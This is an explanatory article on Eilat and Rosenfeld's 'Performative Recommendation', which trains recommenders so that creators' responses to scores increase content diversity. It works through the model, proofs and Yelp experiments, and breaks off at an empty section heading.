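# Eilat and Rosenfeld's "Performative Recommendation": training recommenders so that creators make more diverse content

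## What problem does the paper address, and what makes recommendation "performative"?

A recommender system is software that picks, from a large stock of items such as videos, songs, news stories or restaurants, the few that a given person is most likely to want. Most learn from past behaviour to predict how relevant each item is to each user, then show the items with the highest predictions. The resulting lists tend to be repetitive, since items that score well for one person usually resemble one another. The common remedy is re-ranking, which moves near-duplicates down a finished list or removes them. In *Performative Recommendation*, Eilat and Rosenfeld (2023) argue that re-ranking does not address the cause, because it varies what users see without changing the stock of items. If creators are drifting towards the same style, there is less and less variety to show. They argue that lasting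 diversity has to come from the creators, and that a recommender can give creators reasons to produce it.

Itay Eilat and Nir Rosenfeld, computer scientists at the Technion in Haifa, presented the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2023. They reason that creators want people to see their work, and that work with a higher predicted relevance gets more viewers, so creators adjust their work to raise the prediction. Whoever trains the prediction model therefore determines, intentionally or not, which adjustments bring more viewers. Eilat and Rosenfeld propose making that choice deliberately. They support their proposal with proofs and simulations that use equations to represent how creators respond, and they did not test it with real creators.

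Eilat and Rosenfeld compare their approach against re-ranking with Maximal Marginal Relevance (MMR), which Carbonell and Goldstein (1998) introduced for text retrieval in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*. MMR builds a list one item at a time, each time adding the candidate with the best balance between relevance and novelty. A candidate loses points for its similarity to the closest item already on the list. Carbonell and Goldstein saw the clearest gains in summaries of several documents at once, where repetition is the main problem. Eilat and Rosenfeld's objection starts from the fact that content on a platform changes, whereas documents in an archive stay the same however the software orders them. They accept that re-ranking works quite well on a given list at a given moment. It is also common in practice. Bengani, Stray and Thorburn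 (2023) write in *What is Media Diversity and Do Recommender Systems Have It?* that recommenders in production typically include diversification algorithms.

### Measuring accuracy and diversity

In the paper's model, an item vector lists an item's features, and a user vector represents what the recommender has learned about a user's taste. Both vectors have length one. An item's score for a user is the dot product of the two vectors, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. For a user at (1, 0), an item at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.8 and an item at (0, 1) scores 0. The recommender ranks items by score and shows the user the top *k*.

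Eilat and Rosenfeld measure the accuracy of a ranking with NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), a standard yardstick in search and recommendation. If $y_{r(\ell)}$ is the true relevance of the item in place $\ell$, the unnormalised sum is

$$\mathrm{DCG}_{@k}=\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\frac{2^{\,y_{r(\ell)}}-1}{\log(1+\ell)}$$

More relevant items add more to the sum, and they add most near the top. Dividing by the sum for the best possible ordering gives NDCG, so a perfect ranking gets 1. For example, if items A, B and C have relevance 2, 1 and 0, their gains are 3, 1 and 0. In a list with two places, using base-2 logarithms, the gain in second place is divided by about 1.58. The best list, A then B, yields 3.63. B then A yields 2.89, an NDCG of 0.80, and A then C yields 3, an NDCG of 0.83. NDCG compares orderings of the existing items and does not measure how good those items are. If all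 of them are equally relevant, every ordering gets 1.

Diversity is the average dissimilarity between pairs of items in the top *k*, where dissimilarity is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two item vectors:

$$\mathrm{div}_{@k}=\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{j,\ell=1}^{k}\Bigl(1-\cos\bigl(x_{r(j)},x_{r(\ell)}\bigr)\Bigr)$$

The diversity measure is 0 for two identical items and 1 for two items at right angles. Eilat and Rosenfeld state that it lies between 0 and 1, but the printed formula gives 2 for two items pointing in opposite directions, since their cosine is −1. The proofs in their appendix divide by two, which lowers the maximum for a pair to 1, and their theoretical results are true on that halved scale. The discrepancy is small for longer lists because the printed formula's maximum for *k* items is *k*/(*k* − 1), which is about 1.11 for the ten-item lists in their experiments.

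When the items are fixed, making a recommendation list more diverse can make it less accurate. Suppose item A is at (1, 0), B at (0.8, 0.6) and C at (0, 1). The accurate list, A then B, has a diversity of 0.2 on the paper's printed scale, while A then C has a diversity of 1 and an NDCG of 0.83. A dot-product score can produce the second list only if the user vector points away from all three items, which is odd. A user vector at (−0.55, −0.83), for example, gives A a score of −0.55, C −0.83 and B −0.94. Eilat and Rosenfeld draw a flipped vector of this kind to illustrate the conflict between accuracy and diversity. If B's creator could be induced to move B, the loss of accuracy might be smaller.

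### Predictions that people react to

The idea that people change themselves to suit a model comes from strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets this up as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, a rule that accepts or rejects, and Contestant may alter his features at a cost before Jury applies it. In school admissions, for example, the number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, but parents who learn that an admissions model counts books can fill an attic with unread ones. Acceptance is worth +1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so if he would otherwise be rejected, he alters his features only if he can gain acceptance at a cost below 2. Jury anticipates this and looks for the rule that most accurately classifies Contestant as he was before the change.

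Eilat and Rosenfeld use the same setup (a published model, a cost, a best response) for a different purpose. Hardt and colleagues wanted classifiers that hold up against gaming. In *Performative Recommendation*, the changes are real. A restaurant that starts serving vegan food becomes more relevant to vegans, and its relevance labels change accordingly, so the designer has no reason to resist the change and may well want to encourage it. The learning problem is also harder. A classifier can treat each applicant separately, but diversity is a property of pairs, so the recommender has to anticipate all the creators' changes jointly.

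*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) provides the wider theory. It studies models whose deployment changes the data they later receive, with strategic classification as a special case. Its central concept is performative stability. A model is stable if it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. The paper gives conditions under which repeated retraining reaches a stable model.

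*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) illustrates this loop with watch time. A platform predicts how long people will watch each video and gives more prominence to videos with high predictions, which raises their watch time. Suppose a video's quality alone would produce 10 minutes of watch time, and each predicted minute adds half a minute through prominence. Starting from a prediction of zero, retraining gives 10, then 15, then 17.5, and eventually settles at 20. That prediction is correct, but half of the 20 minutes exist only because of the prediction. If each predicted minute instead added a minute and a half, the predictions would grow without limit. Hardt proves that a large enough penalty on the size of predictions would still make them settle, at a multiple of the quality signal.

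Eilat and Rosenfeld also add a term to the training objective, but they use it to steer the feedback loop toward more diverse content. They focus on how the items change after deployment, whereas in Hardt's watch-time model the mix of videos can shift in almost any way without affecting the retrained predictor.

They also model individual behavior in more detail than most of this literature does. According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), performative prediction relies on smoothness assumptions about how the data move and does not focus on what the individuals want. Eilat and Rosenfeld derive the movement of the data from each creator's incentives. This lets them predict how each item will move, but it requires them to assume a particular account of what creators want.

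### The model and one retraining round

There are *m* users and *n* items, and each item belongs to one creator, who can change it. Each item is represented by a vector of length one, a restriction that follows Hron, Krauth and colleagues' *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (2022). The restriction prevents a creator from raising every score at once by making the item's numbers larger, so the creator can gain only by changing the item's direction. The recommender observes the item vectors and has relevance labels for some user-item pairs. It learns the user vectors but does not observe users' true preferences.

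Each user has a candidate list, a fixed set of items the system may recommend to them. (On large platforms, an earlier, cruder stage usually selects these items.) The recommendation graph connects each user to the items on their list. If Ana's list holds a pizzeria and a noodle bar, Ben's holds only the pizzeria and Chloe's holds only the noodle bar, then the pizzeria is connected to Ana and Ben, and the noodle bar to Ana and Chloe.

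The graph matters because it determines which users each creator tries to please. A creator cares about the item's average score over everyone who has it on their list. Averaging those users' vectors and rescaling the result to length one gives the item's target direction. The creator's best response is to move the item towards that target, but less far when changes are expensive. Without the rescaling, a creator whose users have varied tastes would gain less from any change than other creators would, because those users' vectors partly cancel. In the example, the pizzeria's target depends on Ana and Ben, and the noodle bar's depends on Ana and Chloe. The recommender can give the two owners different targets, but it cannot set them independently, because Ana's vector enters both.

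At the start of each round, the platform trains the recommender by fitting user vectors to the current items and their relevance labels, then deploys it. For a while, users see the same items the model was trained on. Meanwhile, the owners find out how their restaurants score, work out which changes would score better, and after some time reopen with a new menu or a quieter room. Users then label the altered restaurants for relevance, and the platform retrains the recommender on the new items and labels. Because owners change their restaurants in response to the previous round's model, two training methods that start from the same data soon lead to different restaurants. Eilat and Rosenfeld therefore compare methods over whole runs.

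### What earlier models of creators left fixed

Game theorists had been modelling creators for some years. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers*, Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2018) give a small example of how competition for exposure can harm users. Two providers serve three users, and the system shows each user whichever item satisfies that user more. One provider can choose between two items, and she gains by choosing the one that wins her two users instead of one, even though it lowers the users' total satisfaction from 2.6 to 2.0. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz respond by redesigning the display rule. They prove that no rule that always shows something can meet their fairness conditions and also guarantee a stable outcome, and they propose one that sometimes shows nothing. Their platform directly sets the probability that each item appears.

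Hron and colleagues let creators place items anywhere on the unit sphere and studied the Nash equilibria, in which no creator can gain by moving alone. The outcome depends on how much the recommender explores, meaning how far it spreads exposure beyond the top-scoring items. High exploration favours broadly appealing content, while low exploration favours specialisation. Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, traced specialisation to production costs, which in their model grow as a power of the length of an item's vector. When two users have tastes at right angles, an equilibrium in which all producers make the same genre exists only if that power is at most 2. Above 2, producers spread over infinitely many genres.

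In both of those models, the user vectors are given. Hron and colleagues assume a fixed recommender trained on past data, and Jagadeesan and colleagues assume a platform that already knows every vector. In Eilat and Rosenfeld's model, the user vectors change. Their platform controls only the criterion it uses to choose a new model at each retraining. It pays nobody and sets no display probabilities by hand. They describe earlier work as mostly about equilibria, with a system that controls outcomes directly. The point about control fits Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz better than the other two, but the point about equilibria is accurate. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) reviewed models of creators in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* and also found that equilibria were the main concern and that only a handful of works followed the dynamics over time.

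Eilat and Rosenfeld gave up the competition found in the three game-theoretic models, where a creator gains by beating other creators to a user's attention. Their creators gain from a high score even if a rival's score is higher, so they have no reason to leave a crowded style for an empty one. Any pressure to differ has to come from the user vectors.

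## When can a recommender's scores push creators apart?

In Eilat and Rosenfeld's model, each creator moves an item towards its target direction. Call the users who have item $j$ on their candidate lists the item's audience, $U_j$, and let $m_j$ be their number. In symbols, the target direction $\tilde v_j$ is

$$v_j=\frac{1}{m_j}\sum_{i\in U_j}u_i,\qquad \tilde v_j=\frac{v_j}{\|v_j\|}$$

The creator of item $x_j$ can replace it with any item $x'$ of length one. The new item earns a score of $\tilde v_j\cdot x'$, and the change costs $\alpha$ times the squared distance between the old item and the new one. The creator therefore solves

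$$\max_{\|x'\|=1}\;\;\tilde v_j\cdot x'-\alpha\,\|x'-x_j\|^2$$

### How far a creator moves

The squared distance between two vectors of length one is 2 minus twice their dot product. Substituting this into the creator's problem gives

$$\tilde v_j\cdot x'-\alpha\,(2-2\,x_j\cdot x')=w_j\cdot x'-2\alpha,\qquad\text{where } w_j=\tilde v_j+2\alpha x_j$$

The final term is the same whatever the creator does. The rest is the dot product of $x'$ with the known vector $w_j$, and it is largest when $x'$ points the same way as $w_j$. So the best response is

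$$x_j^{\text{new}}=\frac{w_j}{\|w_j\|}$$

Eilat and Rosenfeld reach the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier. The new item is the target direction plus $2\alpha$ times the old item, rescaled to length one. When $\alpha$ is 0, the creator moves all the way to the target. When $\alpha$ is 0.5, the old item and the target have equal weight, so the item turns through half the angle between them. When $\alpha$ is 1, the old item has twice the weight, and an item that starts at right angles to its target turns only about 27 degrees.

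### Why linear scores can send items in different directions

As Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld (2025) describe in *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers*, most work on strategic classification uses a linear classifier, which accepts everyone on one side of a straight boundary, and penalizes applicants for the distance they move. The shortest way across is at right angles to the boundary, so all the applicants who move go in the same direction. If the boundary curves, the directions differ.

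Eilat and Rosenfeld use linear scores, but items still move in different directions because each has its own audience and therefore its own target. They also mention that items confined to a sphere need not move in the direction that raises their score fastest. That constraint alone would not produce lasting diversity, because two items with the same target may turn in different directions but are still moving toward the same point.

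Identical restaurants can have different targets if their audiences differ. The pizzeria is on Ana's and Ben's lists, and the noodle bar is on Ana's and Chloe's. Suppose both restaurants start at (0, 1), which is also Ana's vector, while Ben's vector is (−1, 0) and Chloe's is (1, 0). The average of Ana's and Ben's vectors is (−0.5, 0.5), and scaling it to length 1 gives the pizzeria's target, (−0.71, 0.71). The same calculation with Ana's and Chloe's vectors gives the noodle bar's target, (0.71, 0.71), which is at right angles to the pizzeria's.

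If changes are free, the pizzeria's owner moves all the way to the target. The pizzeria's score with Ana falls from 1 to 0.71, but its score with Ben rises from 0 to 0.71, so its average goes up. If alpha is 0.1, the owner stops a little short, because a 38-degree turn leaves 0.950 after costs, while the full 45-degree turn would leave 0.941. The noodle bar's owner makes the mirror-image choice. The table shows how far apart the restaurants on Ana's list end up if the user vectors do not change between rounds.

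| Alpha | Rounds | Turn of each restaurant from its start | One minus cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 45° | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 38° | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 15° | 0.13 |
| 1 | 2 | 25° | 0.35 |
| 1 | 3 | 31° | 0.54 |

If all three users had both restaurants on their lists, both restaurants would have the same target, (0, 1), which is the average of the three vectors. Neither owner would have a reason to move, and one minus cosine would stay at 0.

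The separation also depends on how much the shared users agree. If the two restaurants shared nine users with Ana's vector, Ben and Chloe would each be one of ten users at their restaurant. The targets would then be 13 degrees apart, and even with no penalty for changes, one minus cosine would reach only 0.02.

### Identical audiences

Eilat and Rosenfeld prove three propositions about what the recommendation graph allows. In all three, they set alpha to 0, look at a single round, and let the recommender choose user vectors without regard to accuracy. They treat one unpenalized jump as a convenient stand-in for many small steps.

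If two items have exactly the same audience, their diversity is zero after the creators respond, whatever model the recommender uses (Proposition 1). The same audience gives both items the same average and therefore the same target. When changes are free, both creators move to that target, and the items become identical. The argument extends directly to longer lists and larger groups of users.

The proof assumes that the target exists. If the audience's vectors summed to zero, every possible item would have an average score of zero, and creators would gain nothing by changing their items. The recommender could preserve existing diversity this way but not increase it.

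When creators are penalized for changing their items, items with the same audience no longer become identical in one step. In an appendix, Eilat and Rosenfeld simulated this case with two items placed as far apart as possible, at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). They gave the items a common target in a random direction and let the creators respond repeatedly. Diversity fell to zero for every alpha they tried. This happens because the best-response formula always places the new item between the old item and the target, so its angle to the target shrinks every round. The only exception is an item that starts exactly opposite the target, which stays where it is if alpha is above 0.5.

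Eilat and Rosenfeld did not retrain the recommender between rounds of the simulation, so the common target never moved, which matters more than their description of the result suggests. Suppose two items with the same audience start 10 degrees either side of straight up, alpha is 1, and the recommender points every user vector straight down. Each item turns towards the target by the shorter route, so one turns clockwise and the other anticlockwise. After one round they are about 20 degrees either side of straight up, and one minus the cosine of the angle between them has risen from 0.06 to 0.23. With a fixed target they would eventually meet at the bottom. But a recommender that alternated the target between down and up at each retraining would drive them to about 151 degrees apart and keep them there. So with costly changes and retraining, items that share an audience can still be diverse,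 though two such items that already coincide cannot be separated, because they would respond identically to every target. The alternating recommender would be very inaccurate, because its user vectors would reverse every round whatever the users liked.

Proposition 1 also depends on creators' goals. In Hron and colleagues' model, creators compete for exposure to the same users. If the recommender explores a great deal, all of them settling at the common target of Proposition 1 is nearly an equilibrium. If it explores little, creators look for niches, for instance by placing an item between a group of users and the nearest rival.

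Jagadeesan and colleagues likewise find that producers with the same potential audience and the same costs can specialise. Their threshold of 2 for the power in the cost function applies to users whose tastes are at right angles. For two equally large groups whose tastes are at an angle $\theta$, and with length measured in the ordinary way, a single-genre equilibrium exists only if the power is at most

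$$\beta^*=\frac{2}{1-\cos\theta}$$

When the two groups' tastes are 60 degrees apart, the threshold is 4, and it rises without limit as the tastes converge. The number of producers does not affect it. Eilat and Rosenfeld's creators do not compete, so Proposition 1 shows that shared audiences produce sameness when creators pursue an average score, not that shared audiences always do.

Separate audiences can matter in other models too. *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studies a model in which users' tastes shift along with creators' styles. In this model, the whole population collapses into at most two clusters if every creator can reach every user, but more clusters can persist if each user sees only the few most relevant creators.

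### Audiences that differ by one user each

When accuracy and cost do not matter, a small difference between audiences can be enough to make two items as diverse as possible. In Proposition 2, two items share at least two users, and each also has one user of its own. Eilat and Rosenfeld prove that some choice of user vectors then gives the pair a diversity of 1, the maximum on the halved scale used in their proofs.

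In the proof, the shared users' vectors add up to zero. Two vectors of equal length cancel if they point in opposite directions, such as (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and three cancel if they are spaced 120 degrees apart. Any whole number above 1 is a sum of twos and threes, so a shared group of any size above one can be divided into pairs and triples that each cancel. Only the vector of its own extra user then remains in each item's average, so that user determines where the item goes, even if the shared group contains a thousand people. The recommender gives the two extra users opposite vectors, and the creators move their items in those opposite directions.

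With a single shared user, the recommender can bring diversity arbitrarily close to the maximum but cannot reach it. Let $s$ be the shared user's vector and $u_1$ the vector of the first item's own user. The dot product of $s$ with the sum $s+u_1$ is $1+s\cdot u_1$, which is positive unless $u_1$ is exactly opposite $s$, in which case the sum is zero and the item has no target. So if the first item has a target, the shared user gives that target a positive score, and the same is true of the second item. Two exactly opposite targets could not both score above zero with the same user. But if each item's own user is 10 degrees away from being opposite $s$, on different sides, the targets are 170 degrees apart and diversity is 0.992 on the halved scale.

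Cancellation can make rankings less accurate. Two users with opposite vectors receive opposite rankings of any two items, so if both prefer the same item, one of them gets the wrong order. Proposition 2 permits this because it does not involve ranking accuracy.

Creators respond to the average of their users' vectors rescaled to length 1, and this rescaling also affects how far they move. Suppose two items share ten users whose vectors cancel, and each has one user of its own. The average vector for each item then has a length of only 1/11, so even a perfectly adapted item would score about 0.09 before rescaling and 1 after it. When changing an item carries no penalty (alpha is 0), the rescaling makes no difference, because only the direction of the average matters. When alpha is 0.1, an item at right angles to its target turns by 79 degrees in response to the rescaled score, but would turn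 by only 24 degrees in response to the raw average. Eilat and Rosenfeld interpret the rescaling as the platform showing creators normalised scores. If creators responded to the raw average instead, they would have much less reason to change when most of their users' vectors cancel.

Eilat and Rosenfeld expect that, with costs and accuracy requirements, audiences would have to differ more for scores to push creators apart, and diversity would increase less.

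### Many overlapping lists

On a platform, the vector that helps separate two items on one list also affects items on other lists. Eilat and Rosenfeld show in Proposition 3 that these dependencies need not keep average diversity low. They construct a graph in which nearly every list is close to maximally diverse.

The graph is a ring of $N$ users and $N$ items. User 1 has items 1 and 2, user 2 has items 2 and 3, and so on until user $N$, who has items $N$ and 1. Every list therefore has two items, every item has two users, and neighbouring items share exactly one user.

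The recommender points the user vectors alternately almost up and almost down. Each item then has one user near the top of the circle and one near the bottom, so its target is off to the side. If the vectors were exactly up and down, they would cancel and there would be no targets. The recommender therefore turns each successive vector slightly further in the same direction, by a small angle $\delta$. This also makes the targets alternate between the left and the right. The two items on a typical list end up $180-\delta$ degrees apart, and their diversity on the halved scale is

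$$\frac{1+\cos\delta}{2}=1-\epsilon$$

Since $\delta$ can be as small as the recommender likes, so can $\epsilon$. The pattern breaks where the ring closes, because the small turns have added up and the last vectors do not fit the first ones. The proof deals with this by counting three of the $N$ lists as if they had no diversity at all. The average over all lists is then at least

$$(1-\epsilon)\left(1-\frac{3}{N}\right)$$

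For 30 lists and an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, the turn is about 11.5 degrees and the bound is 0.99 × 0.9, or 0.891. For 300 lists, the bound is 0.98. The true average may be higher because the three discounted lists may have some diversity.

Proposition 3 shows that a favourable graph exists for any number of lists, but not that real graphs are favourable. The ring is unusually convenient because it has as many user vectors to choose as items to steer, and no item depends on more than two users. Lists of two are also the easiest to diversify, because three or more items cannot all be opposite one another. As in Propositions 1 and 2, creators can change their items without penalty, and the recommender can assign users any tastes.

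When Eilat and Rosenfeld included people who had written few reviews in their data from the review site Yelp, the graph was sparse and many restaurants were isolated. They considered diversification trivial in that graph because the recommender could steer most restaurants independently, which is partly why they limited their experiments to active reviewers. However, their Proposition 1 suggests that restaurants appearing only on the same person's list would all move to that person's vector if changes were free, because their audiences are identical. A sparse graph therefore makes steering easy only where the restaurants on a list also appear on other users' lists, and those users differ from one restaurant to the next.

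## How is the recommender trained, and what did the experiments show?

In Propositions 1 to 3, the recommender can choose any user vectors. A working recommender must also rank current items well, so Eilat and Rosenfeld train theirs on a sum of two terms, one for accuracy and one for diversity. They compare two versions of the diversity term. One measures the diversity of current items, and the other measures the diversity expected after creators respond.

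### Two training objectives

For user $i$, let $X_i$ be the items on the candidate list, $y_i$ their relevance labels and $r_i$ the ranking that the user vector $u_i$ produces. The non-strategic method looks for the user vectors that maximise

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Bigl[\mathrm{NDCG}_{@k}(y_i,r_i)+\lambda\,\mathrm{div}_{@k}(X_i,r_i)\Bigr]$$

Lambda ($\lambda$) is the weight on diversity. When it is 0, only accuracy counts.

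The strategic method uses the best-response formula to work out how creators would change their items if the platform deployed the user vectors under consideration. It then ranks those anticipated items, $X_i^f$, with the same vectors to get an anticipated ranking, $r_i^f$, and maximises

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Bigl[\mathrm{NDCG}_{@k}(y_i,r_i)+\lambda\,\mathrm{div}_{@k}(X_i^f,r_i^f)\Bigr]$$

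Suppose again that the pizzeria and the noodle bar are both at (0, 1), changes are free, and both restaurants are shown to Ana. One model gives Ana, Ben and Chloe the same vector, (0, 1). Another gives Ana (0, 1), Ben (−1, 0) and Chloe (1, 0). Because the restaurants are identical today, any ranking of them has an NDCG of 1 and a current diversity of 0, so the non-strategic objective is the same for both models. Under the strategic objective, Ana's term is 1 for the first model and 1 + λ for the second, because the second leads the two owners to move in directions at right angles to each other.

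The strategic objective measures accuracy only on the current items. Eilat and Rosenfeld leave out future accuracy because it would require knowing how users will judge items that do not exist yet, which they call a challenging problem of causal inference. Existing labels can be misleading. A user who mostly visits restaurants with bike parking may do so because they are in his neighbourhood, in which case a distant restaurant that adds a bike rack will not attract him. The strategic method can therefore steer creators towards items that users turn out not to like, and the platform finds out only when users label the new items. The accuracy term gives some indirect protection, since vectors that rank the current items correctly tend to point towards what users like.

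### Making the objective trainable

Gradient descent, the standard way to train such models, makes many small adjustments to the user vectors. Each adjustment is based on how the objective changes when a vector changes slightly. A ranking provides almost none of this information, because most small changes to a vector leave the order of the items the same. NDCG therefore stays constant until two items swap places, and then it jumps.

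Eilat and Rosenfeld therefore train on a smoothed version of the ranking, adapting existing methods for soft sorting. An exact ranking can be written as a grid with a row for each place and a column for each item, with a 1 where an item occupies a place and 0 everywhere else. The soft version replaces the ones and zeros with weights that vary smoothly with the scores. An item with a weight of 0.7 in first place and 0.3 in second has a soft rank of 1.3, and a slight rise in its score moves its soft rank slightly closer to 1.

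Membership of the top *k* needs similar treatment, since an item is either in or out. Each item gets a weight that falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as its soft rank passes *k*:

$$\sigma_\tau(k-\hat r_j)$$

Here $\hat r_j$ is the soft rank of item $j$, $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how gradually the weight falls. With $k = 10$ and $\tau = 1$, an item with a soft rank of 8 has a weight of 0.88, one at 10 has 0.5, and one at 12 has 0.12. For each pair of items, the diversity term multiplies one minus their cosine similarity by both items' weights, then adds up the results.

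The best-response formula is already smooth, so gradients can pass through it too. A small change in Ben's vector shifts the pizzeria's target, which changes the pizzeria's anticipated response and therefore the anticipated diversity of Ana's list. Training can therefore adjust Ben's vector to make Ana's anticipated list more diverse.

The remaining choice is lambda. The same lambda can reduce one method's accuracy much more than the other's, so in their main experiment Eilat and Rosenfeld hold accuracy roughly equal and compare diversity. They pick a target NDCG, such as 0.9, and adjust each method's lambda at every retraining until the method's NDCG on a separate validation set is within 0.01 of the target. In another condition, they use the largest lambda that keeps NDCG as high as that of a recommender trained for accuracy alone.

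### Tests on artificial data

The first experiments use 200 items, 50 users and two-dimensional vectors, so every item and user is a point on a circle. Users' true tastes cluster around one direction, typically within about six degrees of it in most tests, while the items start out much more scattered. Each user sees all ten of their candidate items, so the recommender cannot make a list more diverse by selecting different items, and any change in diversity has to come from the creators.

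One test varies how much audiences overlap. Eilat and Rosenfeld start with five separate groups, within which everyone has the same candidate list, and then randomly reassign connections between groups. With no reassignments, diversity is zero for every lambda, in line with Proposition 1. It rises sharply once the audiences start to differ, and with a lambda of 1 it is considerable after 100 reassignments. They call 100 reassignments a minimal change, although there are only 500 connections in total, ten for each of 50 users. NDCG falls as diversity rises, and more so for larger lambdas.

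A second test varies how widely users' true tastes are spread. Connections are random, creators can change their items without penalty, and there is only one round. When lambda is 0, diversity drops to zero even when tastes are widely spread. This drop is steeper than expected. Each item is on only two or three lists on average, so the items' targets should still differ if the learned vectors matched such varied tastes. A lambda of 0.05 is enough to produce substantial diversity, and above 0.1 diversity is high and hardly changes. The loss in NDCG shrinks quickly as tastes become more varied, presumably because vectors that follow users' tastes then already point in different directions.

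When creators can change their items without penalty, small lambdas can make diversity swing back and forth over repeated rounds. With a lambda of 0.025, diversity is very high in even rounds and very low in odd ones. Eilat and Rosenfeld suggest that this happens because nearly every ranking is accurate when the items are all alike, so the recommender can spread out the user vectors with little loss of accuracy, and the creators disperse. Once the items differ, a wrong order reduces accuracy more, so training pulls the vectors back towards users' tastes and the items converge again. Larger lambdas prevent the swings when users see all ten candidates. Recommending fewer items makes diversity harder to create, possibly because the items with the highest scores for one user tend to be similar.

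### Do cheap changes defeat the method?

The last synthetic test compares different modification costs, alpha, over several rounds, with lambda set high so that training aims mainly at diversity. When alpha is below 1, diversity quickly falls to zero. When alpha is 1, diversity rises sharply, but NDCG fluctuates from round to round. Larger alphas lead to similarly high diversity, but more slowly and more steadily. Eilat and Rosenfeld attribute the steadiness to creators moving only a little each round, which lets the recommender redirect them at every retraining.

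The collapse at alphas below 1 is hard to reconcile with their other results. In an appendix, they set alpha to 0 and lambda to 1,000, and diversity rises sharply in the first round and stays high. In the Yelp experiment, the strategic method also sustains diversity with an alpha of 0.1. They suggest that it does so in a similar way to the synthetic cost test, but alphas that low led to collapse in that test.

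Identical audiences might explain part of the discrepancy. Eilat and Rosenfeld liken the collapse to Proposition 1, which concerns items with the same audience, but they do not specify the recommendation graph for this test. If the audiences were identical, the best-response formula would make collapse unavoidable at low costs. For two items with a common target, one round of responses multiplies the angle between them by at most

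$$\frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\qquad\text{for }\alpha<\tfrac12$$

This factor is below 1 whenever alpha is below 0.25, so the items get closer every round wherever the recommender puts the target. At an alpha of 0.1, the angle shrinks by at least three quarters each round. At an alpha of 1, retraining can move such items further apart, as in the alternating-target example.

That account has two weaknesses. First, it puts the change at an alpha of 0.25 instead of 1, at least for a recommender that finds the best vectors, because a well-placed target can still separate two nearby items at any alpha between those values. Second, it fits poorly with Eilat and Rosenfeld's description of the appendix test as an intermediate step between the test of varied tastes and the test of costs. The test of varied tastes used random connections, which suggests that the others did as well. If so, the results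 for low-cost changes contradict each other, and they do not explain why. The synthetic test is therefore weak evidence that low-cost changes make the method fail.

### The Yelp experiment

For a more realistic test, Eilat and Rosenfeld used restaurant reviews from Yelp. They took 236 users who had each reviewed at least 100 restaurants and gave each user a candidate list of 40 popular restaurants that the user had reviewed. The lists cover 1,520 restaurants, so each restaurant is on about six lists on average. Each restaurant's vector has 43 features, including price range, noise level, whether it serves Mexican food and whether it allows dogs.

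The experiment runs for ten rounds, and the recommender shows each user ten of the 40 candidates. In each round, the system trains on 20 random candidates per user, validates on another ten, and is tested on all 40, so it has to rank restaurants it did not train on. It also has to predict owners' responses from an incomplete graph, because owners respond to every user who has their restaurant on a list.

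The experiments simulate the owners' responses, with every restaurant moving exactly according to the best-response formula. The strategic method trains with the same formula and, in the main experiment, the correct alpha.

No Yelp user reviewed the altered restaurants, so Eilat and Rosenfeld trained a neural network to supply their relevance labels. The network learned from 113,852 reviews by 1,377 users. For each restaurant a user had reviewed, the training data also included the nearest one the user had not reviewed, as an example of a place the user could have visited but did not. The network classified 72% of held-out cases correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. That figure applies to real restaurants, and the labels for altered ones cannot be checked. To keep the test from being too easy, Eilat and Rosenfeld gave the network more data than the recommender, as well as user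 features that the recommender does not receive.

Eilat and Rosenfeld compared the two methods with a recommender trained only for accuracy, and with that same recommender followed by MMR re-ranking. The table shows how diversity changed at an alpha of 0.1, where creators can change their content easily.

| Method | Accuracy condition | Diversity over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | None | Falls by roughly 40% |
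| Accuracy only, then MMR | None | Slightly higher than with accuracy only |
| Non-strategic | Same NDCG as accuracy only | Slightly higher than with accuracy only, mostly in early rounds |
| Strategic | Same NDCG as accuracy only | Stays level or rises slightly |
| Non-strategic | Target of 0.9 | Keeps roughly 80% of its starting level |
| Strategic | Target of 0.9 | Quickly doubles and stays there |

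The strategic method holds diversity steady with almost no loss of accuracy. Its NDCG on the test items is occasionally lower than that of the non-strategic method, by 0.02 at most. The loss can be this small because many user vectors produce the same ranking. If Ana prefers the pizzeria to the noodle bar, any vector closer to the pizzeria puts the two in the right order, and on a circle that is half of all possible vectors. The strategic method can choose the one that sends owners in the most varied directions. Eilat and Rosenfeld also find that the same NDCG comes with more diversity in later rounds.

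Doubling diversity lowers NDCG further. Under the 0.9 target, both methods end up about 13% below the best possible NDCG. The recommender trained for accuracy alone has an NDCG close to 1, but Eilat and Rosenfeld note that this may be because its restaurants have become so similar that choosing the top ten is trivial. NDCG reflects only the ordering, so the 13% doesn't measure how much less users would like their recommendations. Average relevance would be a closer measure, but the paper reports only NDCG and diversity.

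The gains last only while training rewards diversity, so a platform would have to keep the diversity term permanently. In one condition, Eilat and Rosenfeld ran the strategic method for five rounds and then set lambda to 0, and diversity dropped immediately. The best-response formula leads us to expect this at an alpha of 0.1, because owners move their restaurants most of the way to the latest model's target and retain little of the earlier targets.

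### Higher costs and another measure of diversity

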